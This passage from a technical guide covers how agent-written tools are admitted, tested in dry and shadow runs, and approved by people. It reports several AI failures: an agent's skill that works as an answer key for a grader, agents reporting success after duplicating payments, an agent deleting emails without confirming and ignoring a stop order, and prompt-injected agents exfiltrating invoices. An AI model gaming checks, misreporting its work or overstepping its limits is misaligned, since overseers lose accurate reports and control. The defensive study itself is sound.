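Ma, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *FINSKILLOPS*, combine several of these tests into one rule. Their system, described in September 2026, answers questions about the reports that companies file with the US financial regulator. When it keeps making the same kind of mistake, a language model drafts a skill to correct it. Let S be the current set of skills, s′ the new or revised skill, and S′ the set that includes it. Let V be cases of the kind the skill should fix, and P a set of protected cases, many of which the system already answers correctly. The skill enters the library only if

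Acc(V, S′) > Acc(V, S)  and  Reg(P, S′, S) = 0  and  FalseTrig(s′) = 0.

Acc is the share of correct answers, so the first condition is that accuracy on the target cases must rise. Reg counts the protected cases that were answered correctly with the old set but not with the new one, and must be zero. FalseTrig measures how often the skill activates on questions chosen because it should ignore them, and must also be zero.

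In a trial of twelve rounds, the system proposed 33 skills and admitted six. Five of the rejected skills broke a total of seven protected cases. One rejected skill split complicated questions into steps and improved the answers it was meant to, but it also split simple questions and sent the search for evidence in the wrong direction. It would have passed a test on the target cases alone. In a separate experiment without the protected cases, the gain on the target cases was larger (0.78 instead of 0.62), but three previously correct answers went wrong. On two public benchmarks, the protected cases made a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

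Over the twelve rounds, the share of answers that were not fully correct fell from 20.0% to 12.5% on a separate set of 200 questions. The gate can't be credited with all of this improvement, because during the trial the team also changed how the system selects skills and diagnoses errors. Caution is also warranted because the skills are written instructions rather than programs that act, the records of admission decisions are incomplete, and nobody did the financial expert review that the design included.

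The gate also has weaknesses. The first condition accepts any rise, but a language model could get one more answer right by luck. The target cases come from the same pool as the failures that prompted the skill, so they may not be held out. Zero failures on 120 protected cases also doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. How many clean runs are enough is a question for the promotion stage.

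The shop could use the gate with two changes. It should keep the target cases hidden from the agent, and it could loosen the first condition, since a stored function that is as accurate as the agent's fresh code may be worth having for its speed. "No worse than before" would be a reasonable standard if the shop counts wrong payments separately from refunds that the function passes to a clerk.

Some systems in Li's survey are more lenient about regressions. SkillGen selects new skills by their net effect, weighing the failures they fix against the ones they cause. PSN, which reorganises code that agents have written, accepts a change provisionally and reverses it if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. The argument for leniency is that a strict gate rejects many useful improvements, and FinSkillOps did reject, postpone or withdraw 27 of its 33 proposals. A net score makes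 sense when errors are about equally serious and easy to fix. It suits payments poorly, because ten correct refunds do not make up for a leaked bank account number. Applying a strict rule to serious errors and a net score to minor ones seems better than using either for everything.

### Kinds of verifier

A verifier determines whether a candidate tool passes. It can be a test program, a model acting as judge, or a record of the tool's results in use. Li compares the main kinds by when they run, what resources they need and which faults they can find. The table lists four of them.

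| Verifier | When it runs | Cost | Coverage | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and trial runs | When the agent writes the tool | High | Narrow | Situations outside the tests |
| Language model as judge | At writing and during maintenance | Medium | Medium | Shifts in the judge's standards, and tools that fit its scoring rules without being good |
| Rollback check | At writing and during maintenance | Medium | Behaviour on a set of recent tasks | Anything outside those tasks |
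| Usefulness in service | During use | Low | Whatever real use eventually brings up | Harm done before enough evidence arrives |

The shop can test whether the function paid the right amount exactly once, but a model or a person is better suited to judging whether an email to a disappointed customer is polite. Judging a tool by how useful it is in service takes little effort and is realistic, but it would be reckless as the only check on a tool that pays out money. Different kinds of verifier also tend to miss different things. Running the same test suite twice as often adds little, while someone who knows the carriers might spot the date problem at once by briefly reading the code.

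Code is easier to check than written instructions because a test can run it and compare the result with a known answer. Badhe and colleagues conclude that skills in general can be only partly verified before use. Li reports that the more capable systems increasingly give a candidate provisional status and promote or demote it later.

### When the agent writes its own tests

An agent that can write a refund function can also write fifty tests for it, and the function will probably pass them all. If the agent wrongly assumes that every carrier writes dates with the day first, it will build that assumption into both the function and the expected answers, so the test will pass. More tests from the same agent won't catch the error, because they will rely on the same assumption.

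The radar task on SkillsBench shows how a self-written check can fail. The agent had to extract vital signs from radar signals, and the skill it wrote included a script with limits on plausible results. Li and colleagues found that the limits were too loose to flag the script's own implausible output. The curated skill for the same task compared the first calculation with a second, independent one, a step missing from the agent's version.

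Candidates can also be fitted to the test itself. Li lists "verifier hacking" among the typical failures at the admission stage, and SkillsBench gives an example. An agent had to fix the visual stability of a web app, and it wrote its skill in the same sandbox where the grader would later check the result. The skill named the exact components at fault, listed every page label that the grader checks, and gave an order for the repairs. The agent passed every time with this skill and failed every time with the curated one, which offered only general advice and measuring tools. SkillsBench describes this as leakage and does not suggest that the agent meant to cheat. But the scores don't measure how well a skill works on other apps, so an operator comparing them would have admitted the self-written skill, although it was an answer key for this app and not a method for repairing others.

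The benchmark's rules for curated skills are a good defence against this. Li and colleagues reject a skill if it contains file names, paths, unexplained numbers or expected outputs from a particular task. The shop could run a similar search for order numbers and customer names from its test cases. This would catch a function that hard-codes a test answer, such as "if the order is 48213, pay 12 euros". The agent should also be unable to read or change the grader or the expected answers.

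Independent tests can be wrong as well. On another SkillsBench task, the agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. Its skill included a very confident statement that the scan was in millimetres, and its script converted the units accordingly. In two later sessions, the agent ran the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, by the grader's standard. The curated skill included a specific warning against assuming millimetres. Ten days after these runs, however, the benchmark's maintainers changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading too.

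A failed test can mean that the tool is wrong, that the test is wrong, or that the contract is unclear. An agent told to make the tests pass has no particular reason to work out which, and changing the test may be the easiest way to finish. The shop should let the agent propose a correction to a test but leave the decision to a person, who can check the carrier's record for when the parcel arrived.

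## Dry runs and shadow runs

Once the refund function has passed its tests, the hypothetical shop can give it dry runs, including a shadow run on live requests while the clerks still make the real decisions. These runs are safe only if something reliably stops the tool from acting.

### Separating the plan from the action

A dry run that relies on a test switch in the tool's code, which makes the tool print the payment instead of sending it, is only as safe as that code. If the agent applied the switch to the payment but forgot the email, the dry run would tell customers about refunds they never got. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a similar accident with a program that checks an agent's output for plausible falsehoods. The program's preview runs should have changed nothing, but they saved scores and status reports in the production records until an audit found the fault.

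A safer design splits the tool into a part that plans and a part that carries out the plan. The planning part takes an order number, reads the order and the tracking record, and returns a plan, such as a 12-euro refund for a parcel that came two days late. The agent writes only this part, which runs under an account that can't make payments. The surrounding software holds the payment credentials and carries out a plan only if the tool's stage allows it. In a dry run, the software records the plan but doesn't carry it out. The planning code stays the same at every stage, so evidence from the dry run is still relevant later. Staff can write the applying part once and share it among many tools.

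GitHub built its Agentic Workflows, which entered public preview in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026), in this way. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the agent has read-only access and can only write its requested operations to a file. A separate job with write access checks each operation against the owner's rules and limits and carries it out. This separation is mainly meant to contain an agent misled by hidden instructions, but it also makes dry runs easy. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a preview mode in which the second job prints the operations instead of performing them. An owner can preview one type of operation, such as proposed code changes, and let the others run normally. The protection is weaker for jobs that owners write themselves, because the code in those jobs has to check a setting and skip the real action.

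Some tools are hard to split because a later step needs the result of an earlier one. The shop's email might quote a payment number that doesn't exist until the payment goes through. GitHub's system handles such cases with temporary identifiers, which the second job replaces with real ones as it runs. Temporary identifiers are enough if the later step only needs the number. If the later step depends on whether the payment succeeded, the tool has to plan one step, wait for the result and then plan the next.

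### Four forms of dry run

The forms differ in where the inputs come from and how far each call gets.

| Form | Inputs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed plan | Any | What the tool intends, and sometimes whether the receiving system would accept it | Whether the decision is right, unless somebody judges it |
| Run on a copy | Copied data | The changes the tool really makes, including undeclared ones | Differences between the copy and the live system |
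| Replay | Recorded past inputs | Agreement with many past decisions in a short time | New kinds of request |
| Shadow run | Live inputs | Agreement with today's decisions on today's data | The consequences of the tool's own actions |

Dry runs vary a lot in what they check. Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers, has two kinds. According to its design document, *KEP-576* (2018), a client dry run only prints the object that the user's computer would send, while a server dry run sends the request and the server processes it without saving the result. Trying to create something that already exists therefore fails in a server dry run, as it would in real use. A client dry run misses this error because it doesn't contact the server.

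A server-side dry run goes through every stage except storage, according to the Kubernetes documentation. It checks permissions, fills in default values, merges changes and runs the cluster's admission rules. Some of these rules have side effects, such as deducting from a quota, so the server rejects a dry run that would trigger a rule whose side effects can't be suppressed. The user needs the same permission as for the real request, so a dry run doesn't by itself justify giving a new tool fewer rights. Some values in the response, such as unique identifiers and creation times, will differ in the real run. If the shop's payment provider offers a comparable check, the shop should use it, because a plan that looks fine may still name a closed account.

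Terraform is a program that sets up servers and networks from written descriptions. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that it reads the current state of the real objects, compares that state with the description and lists the changes needed to make them match. The user can save this plan and apply it later. Terraform then performs the saved operations without asking for confirmation, because passing it the plan file counts as approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. It does not accept new planning options at that point, so it runs the same plan that was available to read beforehand. The shop needs the same property, or a clerk could approve one refund and the software could calculate another.

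Running a tool on a copy is the same method as testing a candidate tool in a sandbox. In *AURA* (2026), a system that diagnoses faults in recommendation software, agents can read production data but can change only a cloned code repository. Engineers then check the proposed change and the evidence for it. This method suits code, which is easy to copy exactly, better than it suits payments, which depend on bank systems that can't be cloned.

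Replay is the quickest way to get through many cases. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) recorded every decision of a live agent and used the same production code to rebuild the exact input, so that a smaller model could learn from the decisions and be tested against them. The original model doesn't always agree with itself, so the paper measured how often it did and used that rate, rather than perfect agreement, as the yardstick. It also included a human evaluation in which the judges didn't know which model had produced which answer. The shop could give the same past requests to two clerks. If the clerks disagree on 2% of them, the function can't be expected to match either clerk on much more than 98%.

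For the shop, the hard part of replay is restoring what was known at the time. A tracking record that now shows the delivery date may have shown "in transit" when the customer complained. Testing a function on the updated record makes its task easier than it will be in live use.

A shadow run avoids that problem because it uses live data. Amazon's team did one before switching to a new version of its agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places it after offline tests, simulation and replay, and just before limited live use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses in medicine, with staff recording the model's outputs but not acting on them at first. A shadow run takes time, because the shop gets only 200 requests a day.

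### When the world changes after the plan

A plan that was right when the tool made it can be wrong by the time the software applies it. For example, a clerk may refund the same parcel by hand while the function's plan is waiting for approval. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) found a possible gap of this kind in 56 of 66 realistic agent tasks, where one step reads something and a later step assumes it hasn't changed. Rewriting the prompts to discourage such plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Combining the two steps into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. In the shop, a person's approval can take hours, so the code that applies the plan has to recheck what the plan relied on.

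The simplest recheck compares version numbers. Saxton (2026), in *The best thing I did for my agents*, describes a home system in which the update tool receives the version that the owner approved, reads the current one, and stops if they differ. Terraform checks saved plans in a similar way. According to a reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, it numbers each snapshot of its records and rejects a plan if the number has changed since the plan was made. The check uses only these records, so it would presumably miss changes made outside Terraform that they don't yet show.

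Version checks also stop actions that are still fine. If a colleague adds a note to the order, its version changes and the check blocks the refund, even though the customer is still owed it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared version checks with checks of the conditions that matter, using 16 kinds of operation on a real database. Both kinds of check stopped every action that a change had made unsafe under the declared conditions. When the change was harmless, version checks blocked 80% of the actions and condition checks blocked none. The 80% depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict how often a shop would see needless blocks.

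The experiments also show three ways to get the recheck wrong:

- If the software checks first and writes in a separate step, a change can slip in between. When the researchers forced changes into that gap, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. With changes at random moments, the figure was at most 0.2%.
- If the language model supplies the version number, it may supply the wrong one. One small model, Phi-4-mini, did so in 43.7% of its proposals, and some unsafe writes got through as a result. Stronger models copy numbers more reliably, but the software can simply keep the number itself.
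- If nobody lists a condition, the check can't enforce it. The researchers tried five hazards outside the declared conditions, such as an approval that had expired, and all five got past the condition check.

The contract allows a refund only if the parcel is late and no earlier refund has been made for the delay. The part of the tool that applies the refund can check both conditions and mark the order "refund in progress" in a single database operation. If another clerk has already started a refund, the operation fails and no payment goes out.

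The message after a failed check also affects whether an agent retries. Zheng and colleagues blocked agents' actions in cases where no retry was safe. Agents retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried 1.6% of the time when they were told which condition had failed and its current value. "Refused: a clerk refunded this delay at 14:05" is therefore much better than "Refused: record changed".

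### Making a repeat harmless

Payment requests sometimes time out without showing whether the customer received the money. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services that lost, delayed or duplicated requests. When the payment had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models looked up the result before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still on its way, they found no result, so they retried and duplicated the action in 56% of episodes.

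More careful checking can't solve this. Suppose a refund request times out at t₀. In one case it never runs, and in another it runs after a delay δ. Until then, lookups show no refund in either case. To finish the job, the agent must eventually resend in the first case, so it will also resend in the second if δ is long enough, and the customer will get two refunds. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay Δ, and few services publish one. If there is such a guarantee and new refunds take time λ to appear in lookups, the agent can safely decide at t₀ + Δ + λ.

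The remedy is an idempotency key, a label sent with the request. The service carries out at most one request per key, so a resend with the same key can't pay twice, even if the original arrives late. When every simulated service accepted keys, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry. The software around the agent should therefore create the key. It should also check for duplicates, because agents reported success in 90% of the episodes where they had caused one.

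The choice of key needs some thought. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds it from the agent, the type of action, its content and a period of time:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket).

Including the time period in the key allows the same action again later, which suits a weekly report but not a refund. A refund retried just after the period ends, or by a second agent, would get a new key and be paid again. The shop should build the key only from what identifies the debt, k = hash(order number, parcel number, "late delivery"). It should leave out the amount as well, because a recalculated amount would otherwise count as a new refund. The shop should also find out how long its payment provider stores keys.

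### Sorting the disagreements

The shop now runs the function in shadow for five days. For each request, the function makes its plan just before the clerk's decision takes effect. If it ran much earlier, the parcel might arrive in between, and if it ran later, it would find the clerk's refund and correctly plan not to issue another. The clerk doesn't see the plan, because it could influence the decision. The software saves the data the function read, so a reviewer can later reconstruct how it reached its plan.

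The function and the staff disagree on 28 of these 1,000 invented requests. For each one, a reviewer works out the right answer from the carrier's and the shop's records, without knowing which answer came from the function. Picking the better of the two answers isn't enough, since both can be wrong.

| Finding | Requests | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 9 | The function swaps the day and month in a foreign date | Repair the function and add the case to the regression tests |
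| Staff error | 15 | A clerk overlooks an earlier refund for the same delay | Correct the payment and leave the function alone |
| Unclear policy | 4 | A neighbour took the parcel on time, but the customer got it a day later | Have a manager decide, then update the contract |

Without this sorting, the shop would estimate the function's error rate at 2.8%, about three times the 0.9% that the review supports. Worse, an agent told to remove all 28 disagreements would make the function repeat the 15 staff errors. The four unclear cases can't count for or against the function until a manager settles the rule.

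The function made 9 errors and the staff made 15, but this difference is too small to show that the function is more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten. The errors may also differ in severity, since nine refunds of 300 euros to the wrong people would be worse than fifteen small oversights.

As with Amazon's two versions, the comparison misses errors that both sides share, so agreement on the other 972 requests doesn't prove that they were handled correctly. Suppose the shop extended its delivery times over a public holiday, but the order page still shows the old dates. The clerk and the function would both read that page, wrongly conclude that the parcel was late, and pay. Shared errors are quite likely here, because the agent learnt the job from the same records and procedures that the staff use. The reviewer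 should also check a random sample of the agreements against an independent source, such as the delivery promise in the customer's confirmation email. Even if a sample of 100 contained no errors, there could still be a couple of dozen shared errors among the 972.

After the repair, the shop should rerun the function on the same 1,000 requests as a regression test. Those requests are no longer held-out cases, so the shop needs fresh ones to measure the new error rate, and another 1,000 would take another five days.

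Wu followed this rule. On the first day of its shadow run, the monitor raised a false alarm about star ratings that repeated for good reason. Wu fixed the fault the same day and counted only the 26 days that followed. In that time the monitor raised no false alarms, but it caught no real problems either. In a separate test, it had caught all six known failure patterns but none of four new ones, so 26 days without an alarm were poor evidence that it would catch a new problem. Similarly, if the shop's second run includes no parcels from the foreign carrier, it can't show that the date repair works.

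### What a dry run can't show

A test that sends no real payments gets no response from outside services, so the first real payments may bring refusals or questions that the shop's simulated payment system never produced.

A dry run also can't show how one call affects the next. In a shadow run, only the clerk's payments change the shop's records. If a customer writes twice about the same parcel, the clerk's refund is already on file when the function gets the second request, so the shop can't tell whether the function's own refund would have been recorded properly and prevented a second one.

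Load can also change the results. Zheng and colleagues ran up to 16 programs that kept changing the same records while agents were working. At the highest load, unprotected writes were unsafe in up to 66% of attempts. A shadow run doesn't change any records, so it can't reveal these conflicts. The shop has to separately test the part that applies changes, by sending many simultaneous requests to a copy of the database.

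Even read-only calls can cost money or do harm. The shadow function makes 200 extra tracking lookups a day, which the carrier may charge for or count against a limit. If it sends a customer's address to an outside service to check it, the data has left the shop even if no refund follows. Saved plans also need protection. HashiCorp warns that Terraform's plan files contain sensitive values as readable text, even when those values are hidden on screen.

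A tool may behave differently under test. Its code might take another path when a preview setting is on, or a language model inside it might react to the words "dry run" in its instructions. Splitting the tool into a part that plans changes and a part that applies them helps, because the planning part needs no preview setting and gets the same inputs at every stage. But the applying part still won't have been used live before.

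### When to leave or skip the stage

GitHub suggests previewing a workflow on real events and adjusting it until the output looks right. That is reasonable for comments on code, but for payments it makes the decision depend too much on the mood of whoever wants to launch. Wu wrote the conditions for going live before looking at the shadow results. The monitor could go live only if any pattern of false alarms had been fixed, its running costs were acceptable, and it had either a confirmed catch or a clean record. Wu also worried about waiting too long, having seen caution keep useful safeguards in shadow mode indefinitely.

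The shop could wait to begin approved use until it has explained every disagreement, managers have settled the unclear policies, and a new run after the last repair shows no serious tool error. For now, staff should keep handling unusual cases that never came up, such as split deliveries. The function doesn't have to be perfect, because a clerk will still check each payment during approved use.

The shop should also test the switch between shadow and live mode. Just before the monitor was due to go live, Wu discovered that its launcher never loaded the file with the live setting, so the monitor would have stayed in shadow mode while everyone believed it was live. The reverse fault, a "shadow" setting that lets payments through, would be much worse.

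Some tools can skip the shadow run. A tool that only looks things up can skip it if the lookups are private and use few resources, and if nothing consequential happens automatically with the result. A tool that runs twice a month can skip it because 1,000 requests would take about 40 years. A tool for a job nobody has done before can also skip it, because there are no decisions to compare with. In the last two cases, the operator can go straight to approved use but should keep planning separate from applying, because what the approver sees is based on the printed plan.

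## Human approval and how well it works

In approved use, the refund function makes its first real payments, and a clerk must approve each one. The approvals stop bad payments and yield a meaningful correction rate only if the clerk checks each payment before approving it. Several studies from 2026 suggest that people who approve agents' actions often approve them without checking.

### Approving the tool

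A reviewer first has to approve the function itself. The reviewer reads the code alongside the contract, looks at the test results and the disagreements from the shadow run, and checks the permissions of the account the function runs under. A good test score is no substitute for reading the code, as Amazon's belt tool showed.

The approval should cover one exact version. In OpenClaw's design of about May 2026, a proposal to change a skill stored a hash of the live skill (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). If the live skill changed before the user applied the proposal, the software marked the proposal as stale and would not apply it. The shop could store a fingerprint of the code that the reviewer approved and have the software run only code that matches it.

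An agent's code is hard to review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Just over half had difficulty reviewing large changes spread over several files, and about as many had difficulty spotting problems in code that looks plausible. Keeping the function short helps, as does having two reviewers, one who knows programming and one who knows refunds. The programmer may notice a missing error check but not know that the shop extended its delivery dates over a public holiday.

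### What the approver of a call needs to see

After that, a clerk approves each payment. A good choice is the clerk who would otherwise have decided the request, because they know the rules and can look up the parcel. The clerk also needs the authority to refuse and enough time to check. For the invented shop, a useful approval screen would show four things.

| What the clerk needs | Example |
|---|---|
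| Target | One parcel from one order, and the card that will receive the money |
| Present state | Promised on 3 June and delivered on 5 June; no earlier refund, according to a check made just now |
| Exact change | Pay 12 euros, add a note to the order and send the email shown in full below |
| Way back | None within the shop's control; it would have to ask the customer to return the money |

An approval prompt that shows only a command leaves out most of what the approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Tools that agents write routinely raise the same problem. A clerk asked to approve "run refund function on order 51907" can judge only the function's name and the order number.

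In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing information matters. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke a rule the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows that the request breaks the rule.

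The researchers gave each group of 20 volunteers a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's rule and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
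| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, a consequence statement that only rearranged this information, may have had no effect. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals from this step was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When several steps linked the original data to the request, people shown either of the fuller prompts approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

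Better prompts take longer to read. At the speeds in this study, a shop with 200 requests a day would spend about 1 hour 50 minutes on approvals with the best prompt and 54 minutes with the worst. That seems manageable for a stage that lasts a few weeks, though an operator with thousands of calls a day would have to choose which ones people review.

The prompt should also show what information is missing. Hossain and colleagues' system returns a separate "unknown" verdict when the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for a clean result. If the carrier's tracking service is down, the shop's screen should show the delivery date as unconfirmed instead of displaying the last date on file.

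### Keeping the gate outside the agent

An agent told to ask for approval before acting may usually do so, but the instruction doesn't force it to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to. In the shop, the software that holds the payment credentials should check for a clerk's approval, so that a plan without approval can't reach the payment system. Approval settings need testing too, since GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026) records a flaw, now fixed, that let an agent's call override OpenClaw's approval setting.

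The gate should also be as close as possible to whatever the tool could damage. Nous Research's *Security* explains that Hermes compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. This check does not cover a script that deletes the folder through Python's own functions. On messaging platforms, Hermes therefore asks for approval of the whole script before running it. In a local session where the user has typed the request and is there to answer prompts, Hermes doesn't ask for this approval, and only terminal commands inside the script can trigger a prompt. An agent that saves a procedure as a script may thus avoid a check that would have applied if it had run the same steps as terminal commands. For a tool that makes payments, a gate at the payment system would catch each payment however the agent's code is written.

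The software, not the agent, should write what the clerk reads. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated reviewer in the company's coding agent receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. A clerk who reads "the customer is clearly owed this" above the button could be misled in the same way. Hossain and colleagues add that the software should check again if the action changes after the review.

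When nobody answers an approval request, the software should treat that as a refusal. Hermes waits 300 seconds by default and then denies the command. The agent isn't supposed to retry by itself in that turn, so a user who still wants the command has to request it again. In scheduled jobs, where no one is there to answer, Hermes immediately denies commands that need approval unless the owner has changed the setting. Docker's agent software has a similar profile for unattended runs, in which safe calls proceed and everything else fails without a prompt.

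If a refund is refused because nobody answered the approval prompt in time, the shop should still deal with the customer's request. It can pass the refund to a supervisor or have a clerk handle it by hand. The shop should leave these calls out of the correction rate, because an unanswered prompt doesn't show whether the function was right.

### OpenClaw's drafts and Hermes's approval queue

Reviewing what an agent saves is optional in both OpenClaw and Hermes, though OpenClaw changed its policy several times in 2026. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* describes an experimental feature, off by default, that kept each new skill pending until somebody approved it. Pending was still the default in documentation from about May. According to an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, version 2026.10.4 made automatic learning the default and let the agent apply its own proposals without asking. A test version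 later that month removed proposals altogether. The current official documentation again includes a review option, which saves background learning as drafts.

In this review mode, OpenClaw saves the complete text of the proposed skill with the reason for it. If the skill already exists, the user sees how the draft differs from the live version. The user can then apply or discard the draft. The agent can't load a draft as a skill, so a draft that the user ignores has no effect. This is much better than an earlier approval prompt in OpenClaw's *Chat and CLI authoring*, which showed the proposal's number, target and description, the number of supporting files, and the size of the text, but not the text itself.

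The draft system still has gaps. It covers only what the agent learns in the background, so the agent can write a skill directly when a user asks for one. OpenClaw doesn't announce new drafts, so a user who never opens the list won't see them. Users can save time by asking the agent to read the drafts and recommend which to keep, but the same agent wrote them.

Once the user turns on Nous Research's approval gate for Hermes, the software holds back every creation, edit and deletion of a skill, whether the agent makes it during a conversation or afterwards. The held changes survive a restart, and the user can read all the differences before approving or rejecting a change. On messaging platforms the software shortens the list of differences, so a user who approves from a phone may not see an important change. The user can also approve all held changes with one command.

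In both products the reviewer mainly sees the text of the skill. The documentation doesn't describe showing test results or the permissions the skill will use on the same screen, so the shop would have to add them. The shop would also have good reason to leave automatic saving off, because a support agent reads emails from strangers all day. The early plugin documentation advised against automatic saving when an agent works on untrusted input or often reads hostile emails.

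### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) has the most striking evidence against approval prompts. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask for approval before running most commands. For the study, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it.

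Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the planted command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. A classifier (here, a language model that decides whether to block each command) stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, and did equally well in long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the classifier alone.

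Anthropic also had a language model grade harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users choose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of the difference.

Based on these results, the company replaced most prompts with the classifier. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in this "auto mode", according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

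There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to every approver. Anthropic makes the product and had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad command would not have harmed them. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether the same person would have caught the next one. The fall from 17% to 5% therefore compares different testers at different points, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

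The classifier still let 11% of the planted commands through, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out. In an earlier Anthropic test, a version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. After tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, cutting the share of missed attacks from 12% to 7% on a set of artificial attacks. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

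People did much better in two independent studies. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of those seven.

| Study and type of prompt | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompt | Paid coding testers | One per session | 13.6% |
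| Yan, approval of each action | People without a software background | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | Volunteers | 6 of 12 | 76% |

Of the many differences between these studies, two probably matter a good deal. In the independent studies, more than a third of the requests were bad, so the volunteers reviewing them had reason to expect the next one to be bad. Reviewing was also their only task, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done. A clerk who approves refunds is like the volunteers in that checking is the job, but like Anthropic's testers in that nearly all the requests are fine.

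The independent evidence is also less favourable to automated review. In Yan's experiment, the model that reviewed actions let through about 46% of those that exceeded the user's request, while people approving each action let through about 40%. A classifier can recognise a command that wipes a disk with little information about the user, but to recognise that a booking goes beyond a request for a flight search, it has to infer what the user wanted. Anthropic's classifier also had trouble with this kind of inference.

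### Why attention fades

Automation researchers have long known about complacency, in which people watch a reliable machine less closely, especially when they are busy with something else. In a related effect, habituation, people pay less attention to a warning that keeps appearing. Neither effect requires laziness. If the refund function is right 996 times in 1,000, a clerk who approves everything is also right 996 times, finishes sooner, and may never hear about the four errors.

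In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over the period.

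The agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was deserved. Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure code quality and don't claim to have proved the cause. They think habituation is a better explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. An operator faces the same uncertainty when a tool's correction rate falls, since the tool may have improved or the clerks may have stopped checking.

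Developers who review code carefully don't seem much less likely than others to approve an agent's actions without close review. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for use. However, developers who inspected the exact code changes less often approved four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. The data are self-reported, and the sample was not representative,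 but giving reviewers something concrete to check may help more than warning them to be careful.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. The article does not require a person to approve every action.

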